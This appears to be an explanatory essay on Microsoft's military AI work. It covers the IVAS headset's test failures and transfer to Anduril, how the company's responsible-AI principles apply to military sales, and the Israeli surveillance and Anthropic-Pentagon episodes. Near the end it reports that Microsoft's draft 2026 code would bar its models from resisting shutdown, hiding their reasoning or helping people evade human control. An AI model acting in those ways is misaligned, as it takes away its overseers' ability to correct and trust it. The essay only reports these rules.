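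The headset didn't work well in its next major test, at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with version 1.0 of IVAS and one with its existing equipment, and soldiers used both on live-fire ranges. DOT&E found that the company was more successful in its missions with the existing equipment. On a range where soldiers maneuvered in pairs, they hit fewer targets with IVAS and engaged them more slowly. Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea, headaches or eyestrain. Of those who felt discomfort, more than 80% had symptoms within three hours, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). Soldiers also complained that they couldn't tell friend from foe, which cast doubt on the hope that the headset would spare civilians.

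The headset was intended to make soldiers more lethal, but on that range it made them less lethal. DOT&E later cautioned that it couldn't determine whether version 1.0 was effective in operations, because that version wasn't representative of the one planned for full production. The workers' moral objection was to what Microsoft was trying to build, so the poor results don't resolve it.

The Army bought 5,000 headsets of version 1.0 and 5,000 of version 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025). Microsoft redesigned the headset as version 1.2, with a flat display that soldiers could flip up, and delivered 400 in early 2025.

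### The handover to Anduril and the program's replacement

In February 2025 Microsoft and Anduril announced that Anduril would take over the IVAS program, and the Army approved the transfer on 10 April. Breaking Defense reported in *Anduril gets green light from Army to take over Microsoft's IVAS project* (2025) that Microsoft had by then filled all its production orders. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said the move would involve transferring "employees, hardware, IP, facilities, everything". Microsoft would keep a role as a preferred cloud provider under the deal, according to Defense One (2025). In the joint announcement, carried by Defense and Munitions, a Microsoft vice president called IVAS "a product that soldiers love". The published results for version 1.0 contradict this, and the Army hadn't released its findings on version 1.2.

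The handover ended Microsoft's work on the headset six years after the letter, but it didn't meet the workers' first demand. They had wanted Microsoft to cancel the contract, and instead it transferred the contract and the technology to Anduril, a company that specializes in defense. An ethics board at Microsoft would have had no authority over Anduril's later work. Microsoft didn't meet the second demand either. It kept developing a combat headset for years, and its replies to the letter offered neither a weapons policy nor an external board. The protest has no documented effect on the contract. The Army and its testers attributed the changes to IVAS to soldiers' discomfort, poor performance in low light and unreliable equipment. The protest may have influenced Microsoft's decisions privately, but the complaints known to have changed the headset came from soldiers.

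In April 2025 the Army canceled a planned test of version 1.2, and it no longer intends to test, produce or field any version of IVAS, according to DOT&E. It is replacing the program with Soldier Borne Mission Command, for which it gave prototype contracts worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to the startup Rivet. Working with Army Rangers, Anduril has tried out glasses it developed with Meta and Oakley, and it plans to start testing a new design in early 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* (2026). An Anduril executive said a production award could come in fiscal 2028.

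Terrill (2026) reported in *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* that Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026. Rivet's chief executive envisions soldiers giving orders to an AI agent that commands robots and drones. This would give AI a much larger role than the target recognition and route suggestions the Army wanted in 2018.

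## Did the military pledge fit Microsoft's responsible-AI principles?

The October 2018 pledge broke none of Microsoft's six principles, mainly because they cover how well an AI system works and who is accountable for it, not what it is used for. Microsoft first drafted the principles in 2016 and formally adopted them in 2018, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. The company later objected to some uses of its technology, but on grounds other than these principles.

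### Six principles and one headset

Suppose a headset like IVAS marks someone in a soldier's view as a likely enemy. Fairness would mean checking that the software doesn't mistake civilians from one ethnic group for fighters more often than civilians from other groups. Reliability and safety would mean testing it in smoke, darkness and crowds. Privacy and security would mean protecting any stored faces and preventing the enemy from breaking into the system. Inclusiveness would mean that soldiers who wear glasses or have poor color vision could use it. For transparency, the display could show how confident the software is and why it marked that person. Accountability would require named people to answer for the system and a human to keep control of it.

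A headset could pass all of these tests and be very good at helping soldiers kill. The tests would still be worth doing, because misidentification kills civilians and friendly troops. IVAS 1.0 would probably have failed on reliability, since soldiers complained that they couldn't tell friend from foe. But a pacifist and a general could agree on all the test results and still disagree about whether to build the headset. Microsoft employees had raised that question in the JEDI letter when they asked about "violent application".

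In his written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee, *Strengthening the Role of Digital Technology in Defending the Nation*, Smith (2021) used the sympathetic example of a hostage rescue. Soldiers would use IVAS to plan the raid on a digital copy of the building and train for it in a physical mock-up. During the raid, the headset would combine the building's layout with thermal images, recognize the hostages' faces and identify friendly forces. The same software could recognize someone the soldiers intended to kill, and the six principles provide no basis for allowing one use and refusing the other.

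A separate Microsoft commitment deals more directly with how its technology is used. In *Achieving our mission*, the company promises to assess how its technologies affect human rights. That could rule out some military uses, such as helping to attack civilians. It is unlikely to rule out a targeting aid as such, because the laws of war allow soldiers to kill enemy fighters.

### Who reviews a sensitive sale?

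In 2018, Aether was the committee that considered such questions and advised Microsoft's leaders. Eric Horvitz, one of its founders, said at a Carnegie Mellon University event in April 2018 that Microsoft had given up significant sales because of the committee's work, though he named no customers. The HoloLens workers were therefore too quick to treat the committee as powerless.

Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write company-wide rules and review difficult cases. Employees must report "sensitive uses" to the office and follow its guidance. Microsoft defines these as uses that could affect someone's legal status or opportunities in life, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* for 2023 reported that the company's responsible-AI community had more than 400 people and that 99% of employees had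 completed a training module on the subject.

No known public record shows that either body reviewed JEDI or IVAS. The new office didn't exist when Microsoft bid for JEDI or won the first IVAS contract, so only Aether could have reviewed them at the time. The lack of a record is harder to explain for the IVAS production agreement of March 2021, because the office was operating by then and a combat headset linked to a rifle seems to meet the test of physical injury easily. Reviewers may have approved the agreement with conditions, or nobody may have sent it to them.

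Microsoft and its customer have ordinary reasons to keep some information secret, but Microsoft could confirm that a review took place without publishing its contents. Its website labels the principles and the Responsible AI Standard, the company's rulebook for developers, as external, and the office's page, the policy and the form for reporting a sensitive use as internal. Outsiders can read the rules but can't check how Microsoft applies them, which is why the HoloLens workers wanted an external board.

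Microsoft has since revised the Standard. A later edition of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes extra safeguards for higher-risk uses and separate chapters on the duties of developers and deployers. The Pentagon would normally be the deployer in a military sale, so this division could leave it with most of the responsibility for how it uses a system.

### Why could Microsoft refuse the police?

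Smith gave his fullest account of the facial-recognition refusals at Stanford University in April 2019, two months after the HoloLens letter. According to Reuters, a California police force wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers pulled over and compare it with a database of suspects. Microsoft turned down the sale after concluding that officers would hold too many innocent women and members of minorities for questioning, because the software's training pictures were mostly of white men. Smith said the company had also declined to put facial recognition on cameras across the capital of a country that the research group Freedom House rated "not free". Microsoft had agreed to supply an American prison, where it expected the use to be limited and to improve safety.

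The California case fits the six principles well. The software made more mistakes with some groups of people, so Microsoft could refuse on grounds of fairness without passing judgment on policing. The employees who opposed JEDI and IVAS feared that the technology would work as intended, and the principles don't cover that objection.

This explains only part of what Microsoft did. Cameras across the capital of an authoritarian state would be more dangerous if they were perfectly accurate, since the government could then track every dissident. Microsoft judged the purpose and the customer in that case, so it could have judged particular military uses too.

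Microsoft went further in June 2020, when it announced that it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until Congress passed a national law grounded in human rights. IBM and Amazon also announced restrictions that week, so the decision put Microsoft at little disadvantage against its rivals. Still, the company was refusing to sell the technology to an arm of elected government until legislation passed, a condition it had not placed on military sales when it called for laws on military AI in 2018.

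Microsoft also routinely sets conditions on use. All customers of its AI services must follow its Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct. Microsoft can therefore write limits into a sale, as well as refuse officials as it did with the police.

### What Smith told the Senate in 2021

Smith's testimony on 23 February 2021 was a good opportunity to show what two years of engagement had achieved. His main example of progress was the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon had adopted a year earlier. They require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and also address reliability, safety, transparency and bias. Smith called them a role model for the world. He credited the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, for the principles and didn't claim that Microsoft had influenced them.

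He also praised the ideas of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on the subject. Horvitz was a member, so Microsoft did contribute to that advice. But Andrew Moore, who ran Google's cloud AI business, was also a member, even though Google had left Project Maven and withdrawn from JEDI. A company could evidently turn down prominent military contracts and still take part in the discussion.

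Most of the testimony was about competition with China and faster adoption of commercial technology. Smith asked Congress to set time limits on disputes over contract awards while Amazon's protest was holding up JEDI. He wanted the Pentagon to continue its ethics work, discuss it with the public and encourage allies to adopt similar principles. He didn't name any military use that Microsoft would refuse. He also didn't mention autonomous weapons, even though he had called for an international convention on them 17 months earlier and was addressing senators who help write the annual defense bill.

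Microsoft and OpenAI had also suggested that the government control exports of sensitive technology by building limits into the products. Software would verify who was using a product and block prohibited uses, even after delivery. Smith had foreign buyers in mind, but if the idea is workable, a supplier could use the same method to enforce limits it had agreed with the Pentagon, without switching off a whole service.

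Smith also said that when the company explains its military policy, "almost uniformly our employees do not object. They applaud. Literally." Applause at a company meeting is poor evidence of broad support, because employees who disagree can stay silent. His remark that Microsoft had recruited an "all-volunteer" team for IVAS is more informative. If it was accurate, nobody had to join the project, although that didn't help engineers who had already worked on HoloLens.

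### Cutting off an Israeli military unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, together with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing huge numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but it opened a second review after the report. On 25 September Smith announced that Microsoft had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. The company continued its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity.

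Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians and applies that rule in every country. The rule limits what the technology may be used for, which none of the six principles does. The recordings would have been just as objectionable even if the system had been reliable, secure and fair.

Microsoft had meanwhile dismissed several employees who protested against its work for Israel. Some had interrupted company events in the spring, and others joined a sit-in at Smith's office in August. The company said they had broken its rules of conduct, and most companies would probably fire people for occupying an executive's office. But talent mobility did little for these employees, because they wanted to change a contract rather than their own jobs.

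Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, not the protesters, for the second review. The protests may have made the story harder to ignore, but no public evidence separates their effect from the press's. The protesters wanted Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military, and the result fell well short of that. Action Network's *Tell Microsoft* campaign letter has since demanded that the company stop all AI support for military applications, much as the HoloLens workers had demanded an end to weapons development.

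The episode also showed that Microsoft can miss serious breaches of its own terms because it respects its customers' privacy and doesn't read what they store. It learned about this breach from journalists, who would be much less likely to find one on a classified US network.

### Supporting Anthropic, then signing with the Pentagon

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested Microsoft's view of limits on military AI more directly in early 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had asked for assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the use of its products in defense contracts. Anthropic sued, and on 10 March Microsoft (2026) submitted a brief asking the court to suspend the designation temporarily.

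Microsoft told the court that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines "could independently start a war". Microsoft took some risk by publicly opposing one of its largest customers, and doing so fits Smith's promise to use the company's voice. But the limits are narrow. They would not rule out a drone that chose its own targets in a war already under way, although Smith had said in 2019 that machines must not decide on their own whom to kill. The word "domestic" also leaves out foreign civilians, whom Microsoft had protected in the Israeli case a few months earlier.

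Microsoft also said that its position was consistent with the law and that the government acknowledged this. It was therefore asking the Pentagon to accept limits that it believed the Pentagon already accepted. In its brief, Microsoft supported a negotiated settlement and didn't argue that a supplier has a right to impose conditions.

In its brief, Microsoft argued mostly about costs. It had built Anthropic's products into what it sold the Pentagon. The government had given itself up to six months to stop using them but made the designation effective immediately for contractors, who would have to find, remove and replace the affected components. Microsoft warned of re-engineering and legal expenses and of a new risk in every future partnership. Only one comparable order had become public before, against a foreign company. Microsoft had also announced in November 2025 that it would invest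 up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of Azure computing. The brief mentions a "close business relationship" but not the investment. These interests don't discredit Microsoft's stated limits, but they gave it reason to file even without any ethical concern.

Courts later reached different conclusions about the government's measures. The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A supplier that wants to enforce limits after delivery, as Smith had proposed for exports, now has to answer that argument.

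In May 2026, about two months after the brief, Microsoft and other technology companies agreed to supply AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use". Little else about the terms is public. On its face, the phrase excludes only illegal uses. Microsoft could reasonably say that this limit covers its two concerns, because it had told the court that its position matched the law.

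That answer relies on law that is incomplete and can change. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department wrote that policy and can rewrite it. No US statute bans autonomous weapons in general. The agreement may contain stricter terms that neither side has published. If it doesn't, Microsoft's limits depend on the customer's own rules and how its lawyers read them.

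### The draft code of September 2026

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* and invited comments for six weeks. Revell (2026) reported in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the draft is 37 pages long and would guide model development from 2027. Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft would bar models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

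Microsoft's most relevant rule bans its models from helping to build weapons, launch cyberattacks or evade human control, according to KIRO 7's *Microsoft’s new ‘Humanist AI’ rules ban weapons, demand human control* (2026). The article mentions no exception for the US military and doesn't specify which weapons the ban covers. Read literally, the rule would stop a Microsoft model from helping engineers improve a headset like IVAS, if the headset counts as a weapon, but it would probably not stop the model from analyzing surveillance images, even if officers then used the analysis to choose a target.

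Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, points out that the draft code covers only MAI models, which Microsoft develops itself, and not the other models it uses or hosts. If the Pentagon ran an OpenAI or Anthropic model on Azure, the code wouldn't apply. Where it does apply, it ranks above the deploying organization's policies, so on paper it would take precedence over the Pentagon's instructions. Under the code, a model should fail at a task rather than commit a serious violation.

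That ranking governs only how a model behaves. As Hennis explains, it doesn't change any legal or contractual obligations, and Microsoft isn't yet using the draft to train its models. The code is therefore a statement of intent about future products, and nobody yet knows how it would work alongside an agreement for lawful operational use.

### Do these acts fit the 2018 position?

On a narrow reading, the pledge fit the principles. Smith promised to give the US military Microsoft's best technology and to speak out about its use, and the company has done both. He had left room for different decisions about foreign customers, so disabling services for an Israeli unit did not break the promise. His worry about machines starting a war appears again in the 2026 brief. Refusing to sell a product to the police also doesn't contradict a pledge to the military, particularly when the product was unfair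 by Microsoft's own standards.

Nadella defended the pledge in 2019 by saying that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected institutions. But American police departments and Israel's military also answer to elected officials. If Microsoft may withhold technology from them because of how they would use it, then being a private company doesn't disqualify it from judging how customers use its products, and it needs another reason to exempt the Pentagon.

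One possible explanation is Smith's sense of duty to the country's own armed forces, which distinguishes the Pentagon from a foreign army. It does less to distinguish the Pentagon from the police, who also protect Americans at some risk to themselves. Commercial interest would also explain the pattern, since the Pentagon is a far larger customer than a California police force. The public record isn't enough to determine how much each mattered, because Microsoft has never publicly refused the US military a particular use.

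If the final code keeps the draft's ban on helping to build weapons and Microsoft offers its own models to the Pentagon, the company will have to enforce the ban against the military, write an exception for it, or define "weapons" narrowly enough to avoid the conflict.
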